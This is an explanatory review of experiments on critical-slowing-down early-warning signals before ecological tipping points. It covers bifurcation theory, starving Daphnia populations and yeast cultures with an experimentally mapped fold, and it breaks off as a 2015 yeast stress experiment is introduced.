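# Experimental tests of critical-slowing-down warnings in lakes and laboratory populations

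## Why slow recovery should precede a tipping point

Critical slowing down means that a system's recovery rate falls towards zero as the system nears certain kinds of tipping point. Lakes, fish stocks and flasks of yeast constantly undergo small disturbances and normally return to their usual condition. Theory predicts that this return takes longer as the system approaches collapse, so its ordinary fluctuations become larger and last longer. Ecologists would like to use statistics that reflect these changes, such as variance, as early-warning signals of a tipping point. An observer can compute these statistics without a working model of the ecosystem.

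Such signals would be useful because a system may show little change before it tips, and models of complex systems are usually too inaccurate to locate the threshold in advance (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*). Ecologists call a large, lasting reorganization of an ecosystem a regime shift, whatever its mathematical cause. The standard example is a clear lake that turns green with algae. Only some regime shifts involve a tipping point, and slowing down precedes only some tipping points, so what an experiment can show depends largely on the kind of system it uses.

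### States, drivers and basins

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. In the simplest case this is one number, such as the density of yeast cells in a flask. A driver is an external condition that affects the system. In an experiment, it is the condition the experimenters raise or lower, such as food, dilution or nutrients. Wagener (2013), in *Regime shifts*, calls the driver a parameter and treats it as constant while the state settles.

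A system in a stable state returns to it after a small disturbance. At an unstable state the forces also balance, but the slightest push sends the system away. The basin of attraction of a stable state is the set of starting points from which the system eventually settles there, and an unstable state often marks the basin's edge. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, use the customary picture of a ball in a landscape, where the valley floors are stable states and the driver slowly reshapes the ground. A tipping point, or bifurcation, is the value of the driver at which a stable state disappears or loses its stability. As the driver approaches that value, the valley flattens and the ball rolls back more slowly after a push.

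The recovery rate is how fast the system returns to its previous state after a small disturbance (some authors call this stability). Resilience is the largest disturbance the system can undergo without changing state, which is the size of its basin. The two are easy to confuse, partly because both decrease near one important kind of tipping point.

### The fold, where the system jumps

At a fold bifurcation, also called a saddle-node, a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish, and the system has to move somewhere else, possibly far away. The simplest equation with this property is

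dx/dt = m − x²

where x is the state and m is the distance still to go before the tipping point. The driver pushes m down towards zero. The right-hand side is zero at x = √m and at x = −√m, and these are the two balanced states. Slightly above √m the rate of change is negative, slightly below it is positive, so the system returns: √m is stable. The same check shows that −√m is unstable.

To find the recovery rate, we substitute x = √m + y, where y is a small disturbance. This gives dy/dt = −2√m·y − y². Because y is small, the squared term hardly matters, and y shrinks exponentially at the rate 2√m.

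| Distance to tipping point, m | Stable state, √m | Recovery rate, 2√m | Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

At m = 0 the recovery rate is zero, and small disturbances no longer decay exponentially. Because the rate is proportional to the square root of m, it has only halved by the time the driver has covered three quarters of the distance from m = 1 to m = 0. It falls the rest of the way to zero over the last quarter.

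Wagener explains that close to any fold, a suitable choice of variables reduces the system's essential behaviour to this equation, which is why researchers expect a flask of microbes and a lake to behave similarly there. The distance between the stable and unstable states is also 2√m, so resilience and recovery rate decline together. An observer can therefore measure the recovery rate with a small, harmless disturbance and infer how large a disturbance would tip the system. This inference holds near a fold but is not guaranteed elsewhere, and later work on yeast found a case in which resilience and recovery rate did not change together.

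### The transcritical case, where it dwindles

Populations can also decline to zero without a jump. The logistic equation, dV/dt = rV(1 − V/K), describes a population V that grows at a rate r per head when scarce and levels off at a carrying capacity K. Near K, a small disturbance fades at rate r, so if worsening conditions reduce r to zero, the recovery rate also falls to zero.

In this form the population would stay at K right up to the tipping point, which is unrealistic. Kéfi and colleagues add a grazing loss, −cV, where c is the grazing rate. The stable population becomes K(1 − c/r) and the recovery rate becomes r − c. With r = 1 and K = 10, a grazing rate of 0.5 leaves a population of 5 that recovers at rate 0.5, and a grazing rate of 0.9 leaves a population of 1 that recovers at rate 0.1. At c = 1 both reach zero, and beyond it the empty state is the stable one. This exchange of stability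 between the occupied and empty states is called a transcritical bifurcation.

Recovery slows before a transcritical bifurcation in the same way as before a fold, and the worked example of slowing in Scheffer and colleagues is, strictly, a transcritical one. Before a fold, the average state may change too little to notice, whereas before a transcritical extinction the population visibly declines. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe the event as important but non-catastrophic and probably directly observable. A warning signal in such a population supports the mathematics, but it may give a manager little information beyond a head count.

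### From slow recovery to variance and autocorrelation

Nobody can go on disturbing a whole lake or the climate just to time its recovery. Ordinary random shocks do the job instead, and the theory has to translate slow recovery into something visible in a record of fluctuations. Let x(t) now stand for the deviation from the stable state at time step t. Suppose a fraction a of any deviation survives until the next step, when a fresh random shock with standard deviation s arrives:

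x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

If the recovery rate is k and the step lasts Δt, then a = e^(−kΔt). As k falls towards zero, a rises towards one.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a quantity now and the same quantity one time step earlier. Multiplying both sides of the equation by x(t) and averaging over time gives a times the variance, because the new shock is uncorrelated with x(t) and their product averages to zero. Dividing by the variance leaves a, so the autocorrelation of the record directly measures how much of each disturbance persists.

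For the variance V, square both sides and average. This gives V = a²V + s², and hence

V = s²/(1 − a²)

The variance is 1.33s² at a = 0.5, 5.3s² at a = 0.9 and 10.3s² at a = 0.95. It rises because the effects of shocks accumulate when new ones arrive before the old ones have faded.

Sampling the fold example once per unit of time would give autocorrelations of 0.14, 0.37 and 0.67 for the three rows of the table. Autocorrelation would reach 0.9 only if m fell to about 0.003. More frequent sampling would raise all of these values because the system would recover less between observations, so no single level of autocorrelation indicates danger in every system. Kéfi and colleagues therefore treat the indicators as relative measures that make sense only against a baseline.

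Analysts compute the statistics in a rolling window, a fixed stretch of recent observations moved forward in time, and look for a rise. Scheffer and colleagues illustrate the expected pattern with a simulated harvested population. Far from its fold, the standard deviation was 0.016 and the autocorrelation 0.76. Close to the fold, they were 0.091 and 0.90. If shocks stayed the same size, the formula above would give a standard deviation about 1.5 times as large for that change in autocorrelation, but in the simulation it became nearly six times as large. I would therefore use the formula only to predict the direction of a change.

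Many studies use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In a transcritical decline the mean approaches zero, so this ratio can rise even if the fluctuations do not grow. Researchers added skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, because near a fold the pull back to the stable state is weaker on the side facing the unstable state, and the system lingers there. Scheffer and colleagues note that this effect does not come from slowing down. Researchers also added low-frequency power, the share of the fluctuation that lies in slow swings, because a system that recovers slowly from shocks turns rapid random disturbances into long excursions.

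### How the idea developed

Scheffer and colleagues credit Wissel (1984) with proving that recovery slows in any continuous model approaching a fold. In *Rising variance*, Carpenter and Brock (2006) shifted attention from recovery to fluctuations. They simulated a lake with noisy nutrient inputs and found that the standard deviation of phosphorus in the water could rise about a decade before the lake became eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients). They could measure this rise with a simple time-series model, without knowing in detail how the lake worked. Van Nes and Scheffer (2007) analysed several models and found that recovery typically began to slow far from the tipping point, which suggested that the recovery rate itself could be a usable indicator.

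The 2009 review then combined slow recovery, autocorrelation and variance in one framework and applied it to climate, epileptic seizures and financial markets. At the time, the controlled evidence for slowing at a bifurcation came from lasers and neurons, and it was not yet known whether an ecosystem would behave the same way.

### What the theory assumes

The derivation needs a driver that changes slowly compared with the system's own recovery. Otherwise the state never settles, and the record shows a system lagging behind a moving equilibrium. van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, measured the effect in a simulated harvested resource. At the slowest of four driver speeds, all the runs showed a significant upward trend in the indicators. With the driver moving eight times as fast, the share fell to between 60 and 68 per cent. Part of the drop came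 from having fewer observations before the shift, but the signals were still harder to detect when the researchers held the number of observations fixed. Making the system respond five times more slowly also reduced the share of significant trends, from roughly 90 per cent to about 40 per cent.

Sampling also has to be frequent relative to the system's recovery time. van der Bolt and colleagues use the example of human balance, where corrections take about a third of a second. Thirty seconds of data contain many small recoveries, and taking a thousand readings a second adds nothing useful. For the deep ocean, even some decades of data may contain too few recoveries. The choice of window also matters, and errors in estimating the signals are a large subject in themselves.

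For slowing to give a reliable warning, the noise must be small compared with the basin. In one of Wagener's simulations, large shocks pushed the system out of its basin at about step 2,150. Autocorrelation had been rising beforehand, but extrapolating the rise put the shift at about step 2,500. A large shock can also cause a shift when the driver is constant, with no slowing beforehand.

Finally, the system must start near a steady state and lose stability smoothly, with its recovery rate falling gradually to zero. Chaotic systems need not do so. Wagener gives an equation whose solution fluctuates within fixed limits for ever when its driver is 4, but eventually escapes to a distant state when the driver is 4.00001. The autocorrelation is close to zero in both cases. Boettiger and colleagues review a model in which the variance falls before a population collapses. They also describe a model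 of juveniles, adults and predators in which the warning signals appeared only when noise affected the juveniles alone, and then only in the juvenile numbers. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that in systems with several variables, the usual indicators may emerge only very close to the tipping point.

A signal can also arise with no tipping point ahead. Kéfi and colleagues ran one grazing model with three carrying capacities, which produced a fold, a sharp but continuous decline and a gentle decline with no bifurcation. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three, but less steeply in the gentle decline. A lake's autocorrelation may also rise because the weather becomes more persistent, even if the lake's recovery rate stays the same. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) treats spurious slowing from correlated noise as the sharpest available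 test of any early-warning theory.

### Why old records could not settle the matter

Researchers first looked for these signals in past collapses. Scheffer and colleagues report an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate changes, but those eight were chosen because they were abrupt changes. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) explain in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that a forecaster needs to know the chance that a system showing a signal will collapse, which is different from the share of collapsed systems that showed a signal. When they simulated systems and examined only those that had shifted purely by chance, the common warning statistics gave an elevated rate of false positives. Presumably a run of shocks that happens to carry a system out of its basin looks, in hindsight, much like a slow and growing fluctuation.

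Researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they analyze records. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that they can choose a variable, filter and threshold that give accurate signals for past tipping points but fail on future ones. In the lake record behind *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition*, variance rose and autocorrelation fell in the 10 to 30 years before the lake became eutrophic. The proposed explanation is flickering, in which large shocks push a system back and forth between two stable states before it stays in one. That may well be right for this lake, but if either a rise or a fall in autocorrelation can count as a warning once the outcome is known, the record is a weak test of slowing down.

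A historical record usually doesn't reveal the mechanism behind a shift, and past climate changes have no control in which the driver stayed constant. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that the early work often assumed a fold without saying so. Wagener examined temperatures before the end of the last glaciation and found autocorrelation near one, with little clear increase once he included error bounds. He judged a chance shift more probable than a fold.

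Unlike these records, an experiment lets researchers choose the systems before anyone knows the outcome, control the driver and keep comparable systems undisturbed. In simple cases, they can also manipulate the system to show that it has a fold, which Boettiger and colleagues consider necessary for using slowing down as a warning. Such tests were still rare in 2011, especially for whole ecosystems, according to Carpenter et al. (2011), who reported one. Microbes are easier to test because they reproduce quickly and a laboratory can follow many replicate populations at once, as Kardar notes in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, a commentary on a yeast experiment. He also notes that a flask lacks the fluctuating environment and the many other species that natural populations interact with.

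## Water fleas starved to extinction

In *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, Drake and Griffen (2010) tested the theory on living animals by cutting their food until populations died out. They used *Daphnia magna*, a water flea a few millimetres long that lives in ponds and eats algae. A generation took about two weeks, so the researchers could follow many populations from health to extinction within a year.

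The researchers split 60 populations at random into two groups of 30. One group kept a constant ration. The other began on 400 microlitres of food a day, and from day 154 the researchers cut its ration by a quarter about once a month, to 300, then 225, 169, 127 and 95. Any lasting difference between the groups had to come from the food cuts or from chance, and chance was an unlikely explanation with 30 populations in each group.

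### Dating the tipping point

To measure how early a warning came, the researchers dated the tipping point using the growth rate, which is a population's size at one count divided by its size at the previous count. At a growth rate of 1, births just replace deaths. A later microcosm experiment, *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, used the same method, which it describes as calculating the growth rate between successive counts, smoothing it, and finding when it falls below 1 and stays there. For the starving water fleas, this put the tipping point at about day 271 and no later than day 316. The populations went extinct after 297 days on average, 26 days (about two generations) after the best estimate of the tipping point.

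This method could date the tipping point too early. A population at its carrying capacity has a growth rate of about 1. If less food lowers the capacity, the population shrinks for a while and its growth rate drops below 1, even if it would later have settled at a smaller size. The tipping point comes only when the growth rate is below 1 even with very few animals competing for the food. Food was cut about every two generations, so the populations had little time to settle. In the microcosm experiment, some of the deteriorating populations never appeared to cross a tipping point, and one population in constant conditions appeared to cross one. The microcosm researchers attributed the missing crossings mainly to counting error.

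### Thirty populations at once

Drake and Griffen tracked the coefficient of variation, autocorrelation, skewness and spatial correlation, which measures how closely neighbouring parts of a population's habitat resemble each other. All four indicators gave evidence of the approaching tipping point in the starving group, but the populations on constant food did not show the same patterns.

These were ensemble statistics, computed across many replicate populations at one time. For the coefficient of variation, the researchers divided the standard deviation of all the starving populations' sizes on a given day by the mean size. Someone watching a single wild population has only one number for each day and must use a stretch of past days in place of replicates.

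The ensemble is the better test of the theory. The variance in the formulas for slowing down is an average over many possible histories of the same system, and 30 populations provide 30 such histories. If they vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, the sampling error of their standard deviation is about 13 per cent. Successive counts of one population are much less informative because each resembles the last. For estimating a variance, n counts with autocorrelation a are equivalent to roughly n(1 − a²)/(1 + a²) independent ones. A single record therefore becomes less informative as the population slows down and a rises, which is when the observer most needs it. Sixteen counts are equivalent to about ten independent ones when a is 0.5, and to fewer than two when a is 0.9.

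Ensemble statistics can also be misleading. If some populations shrink as soon as food is cut and others only after a few weeks, the spread across the group widens, and populations that are larger than average one week are mostly still larger the next. The ensemble variance and autocorrelation then both rise, even if no individual population is recovering more slowly from small disturbances.

The researchers also built two composite indices, W1 and W2, by putting indicators on a common scale and adding them up. If an indicator normally averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, a reading of 0.5 counts as 2. W1 used the control populations as its baseline for what was normal, whereas W2 used only the deteriorating populations. Both improved prediction, but W2 was weakened because the young populations had gone through large swings of their own before the food cuts began, and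 a baseline that includes those swings makes later fluctuations look ordinary. Drake and Griffen concluded that a warning system needs reliable data from before the deterioration starts, which managers won't have if they begin counting a species only once it seems to be in trouble.

### Was it a warning 110 days ahead?

The experiment's best-known result is that the indicators showed evidence of the tipping point as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before it occurred. Dating the tipping point to day 271 puts the first signal on day 161, a week after the researchers first cut the food on day 154. The water fleas were then still receiving three quarters of their original ration, and probably three more cuts followed before the tipping point.

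Theory allows some slowing at that stage, because the recovery rate can fall linearly as conditions worsen before a transcritical bifurcation. If the cuts came exactly 30 days apart, the ration on day 271 was 127 microlitres. Going from 400 to 300 would then cover more than a third of the distance to that ration, and the recovery rate might fall by a similar share. But a slower recovery rate produces larger and longer fluctuations only after shocks have accumulated, and a week is only half a generation. A sudden food shortage can change the numbers in every tank within days, so an indicator that responds this quickly more likely reflects the shortage itself.

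If the tipping point came on day 316, the latest possible date, then the warning came on day 206. That is 52 days and almost four generations after the first cut, a more plausible amount of time for slow recovery to show. But the populations would then have died out, on average, 19 days before the tipping point. This is possible, because small populations can die out by chance before they reach a tipping point, but if most of them did, the experiment would be weaker evidence about tipping points than it seems.

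Comparison with the control group shows that cutting food changed the indicators, and it rules out the populations' aging in the laboratory as the sole cause. It does not show whether the indicators responded to nearness to a tipping point or to deterioration. Testing that would take a third group whose ration was cut to 300 and then held there. Those populations would undergo the same first cut without being on the way to extinction. If W1 rose just as much in them, it would be measuring hardship rather than nearness to a tipping point.

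Models suggest that this might well happen. Kéfi and colleagues found that the indicators also rose in a simulated smooth decline, and before a Hopf bifurcation, at which a steady population starts to cycle. The indicators therefore show that a system has become more sensitive to disturbance, but not what kind of change is ahead or when it will come. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, describe classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no critical transition.

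Kéfi and colleagues still see a use for such general indicators, since a loss of stability can matter even if no catastrophe follows. That seems right for a fishery or a nature reserve, where a manager may want to know that a population copes less well with shocks. But claiming to detect a loss of stability is weaker than claiming to give 110 days' notice of extinction, and acting on every such signal costs money.

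### A decline anyone could see

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) objected that the transition in the water-flea experiment was probably transcritical, and so not catastrophic, and that nobody had determined the tipping point directly by experiment. They studied yeast, in which they could map a fold bifurcation.

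Drake and Griffen had themselves called the bifurcation transcritical, so the first objection limits what the experiment can support but does not show that they made an error. As in any transcritical decline, a population count would already have given a manager reason to worry.

The falling numbers also complicate the evidence. Births and deaths are partly random, and this randomness matters more in small populations. If it is the main source of noise, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the population size, so the coefficient of variation rises as the population shrinks. A population that fell in proportion to its ration, from 400 to 95, would double its coefficient of variation even if its recovery rate stayed the same. Drake and Griffen distinguished the effects of small population size from slowing down, but the coefficient of variation reflects both.

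The ecologist Carl Boettiger went through the article's data and supplement in *Warning Signals in Ecological Systems* (2011), an entry in his public laboratory notebook. He noted that the main article used only ensemble data, and he read the supplement as showing that every indicator except the coefficient of variation was wrong more often than right. This is one reader's informal note and should not carry much weight alone. If he read the supplement correctly, however, the most dependable indicator was the coefficient of variation, which can rise as a population shrinks, even without any slowing.

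Boettiger also objected that the data did not look like a transcritical bifurcation, because Drake and Griffen emphasized a change in the average population, which the plain logistic equation does not predict. This objection is less convincing, since the average falls once the model includes a loss such as grazing, and water fleas would be expected to decline on a quarter of the food. The harder problem is that food can affect both the growth rate and the carrying capacity, and only a fall in the growth rate slows recovery in the logistic model.

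A later experiment on the alga *Chlorella vulgaris* dealt with this by measuring the two separately. In *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, the researchers first measured how growth rate and carrying capacity changed with temperature. They used a logistic model with those measurements to predict how autocorrelation, recovery rate and the coefficient of variation should behave near a transcritical extinction, then compared the predictions with replicated populations. A match with such a prediction is harder to explain away than a rise in an index, because the model predicts in advance how much of the change should come from slower recovery.

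### What one population could have told an observer

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings analysed one of the 60 water-flea populations, labelled H6, using 16 observations from the period when the experimenters were driving it towards collapse. They picked H6 because its variance rose, so it was a favourable case and cannot show how often the other populations gave a signal.

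Boettiger and Hastings's method compares two explanations of the same record. In one, the population fluctuates around a steady state with a constant recovery rate. In the other, it moves steadily towards a fold and its recovery rate falls. They fitted both models to the 16 observations, then used each fitted model to simulate 500 new records. Since they knew which model had produced each record, they could count how often a warning method detected an approaching collapse and how often it raised a false alarm in a stable population.

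They used the usual method, computing variance in a rolling window, here half the length of the record, and measuring its trend with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the statistic always rises, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no trend. In H6, variance had a τ of 0.72 and autocorrelation had a τ of 0. Strong trends turned out to be common by chance, so the rise in variance is not as clear a warning as it looks. In one simulated stable system, autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.7.

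They also tested a likelihood method, which measures how much better the model of approaching collapse fits a record than the stable model does. The table gives the error rates for H6 and for a longer simulated record of 40 observations.

| Record and method | Collapses caught when 5% of stable systems raise a false alarm | False alarms when the method catches 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|
| H6, variance trend | 5.0% | 81% |
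| H6, likelihood | 34% | 35% |
| Simulated record, variance trend | 25% | 49% |
| Simulated record, likelihood | 61% | 55% |

For a population like H6, the variance trend detected no more collapses than a random alarm would. The likelihood method did better but still missed two thirds of them at the stricter setting. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 monitored populations are approaching collapse. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the likelihood method would raise 34 correct alarms and 45 false ones. The variance trend would raise 5 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so a population that triggered an alarm would have a 10 per cent chance of approaching collapse, the same as before the alarm.

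These figures come from simulations based on one population. The collapse model also assumes a fold bifurcation, whereas the water fleas probably approached a transcritical one. A method that also used the visible fall in numbers might do better. Boettiger and Hastings still regard their set-up as a best case for the usual indicators, because the simulated collapses satisfied the indicators' assumptions. The main obstacle was the shortage of data. Drake and Griffen could detect a difference between groups of 30 populations, but 16 counts of one population were too few for a rise in variance to be strong evidence of a coming collapse.

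## Yeast with an experimentally mapped tipping point

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, who had objected to the water-flea experiment, wanted to locate a fold bifurcation experimentally in a living population and then look for warning signals as the population approached it. They grew budding yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, in sucrose, a sugar that yeast cells digest cooperatively.

### Why sparse yeast dies out

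Yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell membrane, using the enzyme invertase to split it into glucose and fructose. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sanchez and Gore, 2013) reports that about 99 per cent of these sugars drift away from the cell that produced them. Cells in a dense culture largely make up for the loss by taking in sugar released by their neighbours, but cells in a sparse culture grow slowly on the little they retain. *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* describes a more extreme case, in which laboratory yeast could not grow from a single cell when sucrose was scarce.

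Very crowded cells competed for food, so growth per cell was fastest at intermediate densities, about 40 per cent faster than at low density. Ecologists call the benefit of having others nearby an Allee effect, and they call it strong if a population below some critical density shrinks. Fish that need a school for protection from predators may also do worse at low density.

Sparse yeast still grows, though slowly, so the researchers had to add mortality by removing cells. Once a day they moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium containing 2 per cent sucrose and left the rest behind. A dilution factor of 750 means that they transferred one part in 750. The culture then has to multiply 750-fold, or double about nine and a half times, before the next transfer to keep the same density.

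At a dilution factor of 250, even the sparsest cultures survived, so they must have been able to multiply at least 250-fold in a day. At 500, sparse cultures died out and denser ones persisted. The population had two stable states, a thriving one and extinction, and its starting density determined which it reached.

### Drawing the fold from data

To find the boundary between the two outcomes, the researchers started cultures at many densities and measured each one daily for six days. They divided each day's density by the previous day's and plotted this ratio against the previous day's density. Where the ratio is 1, the density does not change from one day to the next.

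The plotted ratio crossed 1 at two densities. The higher density was stable, and cultures returned to it from either side. The lower density was unstable, so a culture slightly above it grew towards the stable density and one slightly below it died out. Among replicates that started close to the unstable density, some survived and others died out, as one would expect if small random differences determined the outcome.

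The researchers repeated the procedure at eight dilution factors. As they raised the factor, the stable density fell and the unstable density rose until the two met at a fold bifurcation, beyond which extinction was the only stable state. A simple model with slow growth at low density and faster growth at higher density reproduced the measured bifurcation diagram, using parameter values that agreed well with separate measurements.

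Dai, Vorselen and colleagues found two stable states at dilution factors from 500 to 1,600. Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu later rebuilt the system in a second laboratory and found a stable population at 1,400 but extinction at 1,600. Their fitted model placed the fold at about 1,505. They explain in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* (2018) that both equilibrium densities are hard to measure close to the fold, because cultures take longer to settle and noise obscures where they are heading. The fold's position is therefore uncertain by perhaps 100 units of dilution, but its existence is well supported.

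### A day of salt

The map implies that yeast should tolerate less disturbance as dilution increases, because the gap between the stable and unstable densities narrows. To test this, the researchers kept populations at dilution factors of 250, 500, 750 and 825 for four days to let them settle, then exposed them to 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Populations at the lower factors recovered, while those at the higher factors fell below the unstable density and died out. Physics World reported that among the survivors, density dropped further and recovered more slowly at higher dilution.

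The salt test probably exaggerates how fast the basin shrinks. Populations at high dilution did have less room to fall, but the test also reduced them more, because the cultures still underwent their usual dilution while salt suppressed their growth. If they all multiplied equally little that day, a culture diluted 825-fold would shrink by a factor 3.3 times as large as one diluted 250-fold.

Sanchez and Gore ran a cleaner test by changing only the dilution. They raised the dilution factor from 667 to 32,000 for one day in six pure yeast populations, in which every cell made invertase, and all six survived. They did the same to six mixed populations, in which only about 9 per cent of the cells made invertase and the rest lived off the sugar these released, and all six died out. From tests at ten shock strengths, they estimated that mixed populations had about a fifth of the resilience of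 pure ones. Cell counts would have revealed almost none of this difference, because mixed populations were less than 10 per cent smaller before the shock.

### Larger and slower fluctuations

To measure the warning signals, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues let populations settle at each of several fixed dilution factors, then followed at least 46 replicates at each factor for five days. As with the water fleas, they calculated ensemble statistics, in this case from each replicate's deviation from that day's average density.

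The researchers reported autocorrelation as a time, −1/ln(a), where a is the correlation from one day to the next. This is how long a deviation takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its initial size. An autocorrelation time of two days corresponds to a = 0.61, and one of seven days to a = 0.87.

| Statistic | Change as dilution increased | Dilution factor at which the rise began |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | Rose more than fourfold | About 1,000 |
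| Standard deviation | More than doubled | About 1,000 |
| Autocorrelation time | From under 2 days to more than a week | Above 1,200 |
| Skewness | No systematic change | None |

These changes are too large to be sampling error. With 46 independent replicates and roughly bell-shaped fluctuations, the error in a standard deviation is about 10 per cent. If random shocks stay the same size, the formula V = s²/(1 − a²) predicts that the standard deviation will grow 1.6-fold as the autocorrelation time rises from two days to seven. Slower recovery can therefore account for much of the observed doubling.

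The fourfold rise in the coefficient of variation is less impressive than it looks, because part of it comes from a falling mean. If the standard deviation only roughly doubled, the average density must have fallen by about half, so the yeast was visibly declining before the fold. Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023) point out in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* that a falling average does not show what kind of transition lies ahead, since it could equally precede a smooth change.

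As in the water-flea ensemble, lasting differences between replicates could also have produced some of the signal. Near a fold the stable density becomes very sensitive to conditions, so cultures that always receive slightly different amounts of fresh medium would settle further apart and stay apart. This makes the researchers' direct measurement of recovery valuable. They found that populations also took clearly longer to return to the stable density closer to the fold.

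### When the signals became detectable

The salt killed populations at dilution factors no higher than 825, whereas the standard deviation and coefficient of variation began to rise substantially only at about 1,000. Both rose before the fold, but a manager watching them would have seen little change in populations that a large one-day shock could already destroy.

Proverbio and colleagues reanalysed the experiment's public data, formally testing whether the fluctuations at each dilution factor differed from those at the lowest. They required a p value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a hundred times. The difference in variance met this threshold at a dilution factor of 1,133, one step later than the original estimate of about 1,000. Entropy, another measure of how widely the densities are spread, met it at 1,000. The test combined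 five days of readings into one distribution, but a culture's readings on successive days are far from independent near the fold, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p values suggest.

Proverbio and colleagues also got a significant signal at 750 by combining entropy with the coefficient of variation. They tried this combination after seeing the coefficient of variation do well in the same data, so the earlier warning needs confirming in a new experiment.

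Autocorrelation was less dependable. In the reanalysis, it first fell and then rose sharply just before the fold. Proverbio and colleagues speculate that yeast's sugar uptake and density may change on similar timescales, whereas the simplest theory assumes that one process is much faster than the other. They recommend experiments to check this. An observer relying on autocorrelation alone would have been warned later, and at moderate dilution might have concluded that the population was becoming safer.

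### Why skewness stayed flat

Theory had suggested that skewness would grow near a fold because the valley flattens more on one side than the other. Drake and Griffen had found some support for this in water fleas, but in yeast, skewness rose and fell without a trend.

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues simulated their populations to find out why they had detected no change in skewness. In the simulations, about 46 replicates were too few to detect one. Both sides of the valley also became flatter as dilution increased, and the size of the skewness decreased, contrary to the earlier argument. A larger experiment might therefore have shown a trend in the unexpected direction.

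Proverbio and colleagues add that the result depends on the noise. Random shocks of constant size in a symmetrical valley produce no skewness, but shocks whose size depends on the population's density can make the fluctuations lopsided. Skewness may work as a warning in some systems, but an observer would first need to know a good deal about the noise.

### What a known fold settles

Earlier experiments had found warning signals before transitions, but researchers had inferred the type of transition from models. In yeast, one laboratory measured both the fold and the signals in the same system, so the population was known to be approaching a fold. Stephen Carpenter, who led the first whole-lake test, told MIT News that this combination was the study's biggest contribution. He said that in many systems one can be fairly sure a threshold exists without knowing exactly where it is.

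The financial economist Didier Sornette told Physics World that there was "not much surprise" in a result that theory already explained well. He has a point about the mathematics, because if a population has a fold and the noise is small, recovery must slow down somewhere before the fold. But mathematics alone could not show whether the slowing would begin early enough, and grow large enough, to stand out from the noise in a living population. In yeast, the slowing stood out at about two thirds of the dilution factor that caused collapse.

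Recovery can also indicate roughly how far away the fold is. Ghadami and colleagues measured recoveries from large disturbances at dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300 and extrapolated to the point where recovery would stop. They forecast a fold at 1,582, within the range of 1,400 to 1,600 they had found by direct observation. But their model put the fold at 1,505, and by that estimate the forecast overstated the distance from 1,300 to the fold by more than a third.

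The experiment did not test whether the signals distinguish a fold from a gentler transition. That would require a matching population that declines to zero without a jump. Yeast fed on glucose would presumably do this, because it does not need to digest glucose cooperatively.

### From test tubes to a single declining population

Fishery managers have only one cod stock to measure, so they can't compare replicate populations as the yeast experiment did. Near the fold, with an autocorrelation time of a week, it would take about 320 daily measurements of one yeast population to estimate variance as well as from 46 independent replicates on a single day. Conditions would have to stay constant throughout, or the estimate would mix data from safe and dangerous periods. Lei Dai told Physics World that monitoring fish stocks might take a measurement every few months for several decades. His team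 suggested looking for signals in space as well as in time, and later tried this in linked yeast populations.

The researchers also chose yeast and sucrose because they expected this combination to produce a fold, so the experiment doesn't show how many wild populations have one. Even wild yeast may not behave like the laboratory cultures. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, describe shared invertase as a well-established laboratory model of cooperation with little supporting evidence from nature. They found that all 110 wild strains they examined produced their own invertase. Jeff Gore, who led the tipping-point experiment, called it "the simplest case you could possibly imagine" and planned to add a second species or strain.

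Each population behind these statistics stayed at one dilution factor and had time to settle, and none was on its way to collapse. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, liken these conditions to an environment that deteriorates infinitely slowly. The results therefore show how far from the fold, measured in dilution, the signals appear, but not how many days of warning they would give. Simulations in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* also show that the driver's speed can affect how easy the signals are to detect. To find out whether the signals still appear while conditions keep worsening, the yeast laboratory had to keep raising the dilution until its populations collapsed.

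## The same yeast under different stresses

In their 2015 experiment, Dai and colleagues made one group of yeast populations collapse by raising the dilution, and a second group collapse by taking away its sucrose. Previous experiments had each used a single stress. Using the same species and culture method for both groups let the researchers test whether a signal that works under one stress works as well under another.

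The first group spent four days at a dilution factor of 500 in 2 per cent sucrose, and then the researchers raised the factor by 10 per cent a day. The second group began in 5 per cent sucrose, and from the fourth day the researchers cut the concentration by 20 per cent a day, keeping the dilution factor at 500. Control populations stayed in the starting conditions.

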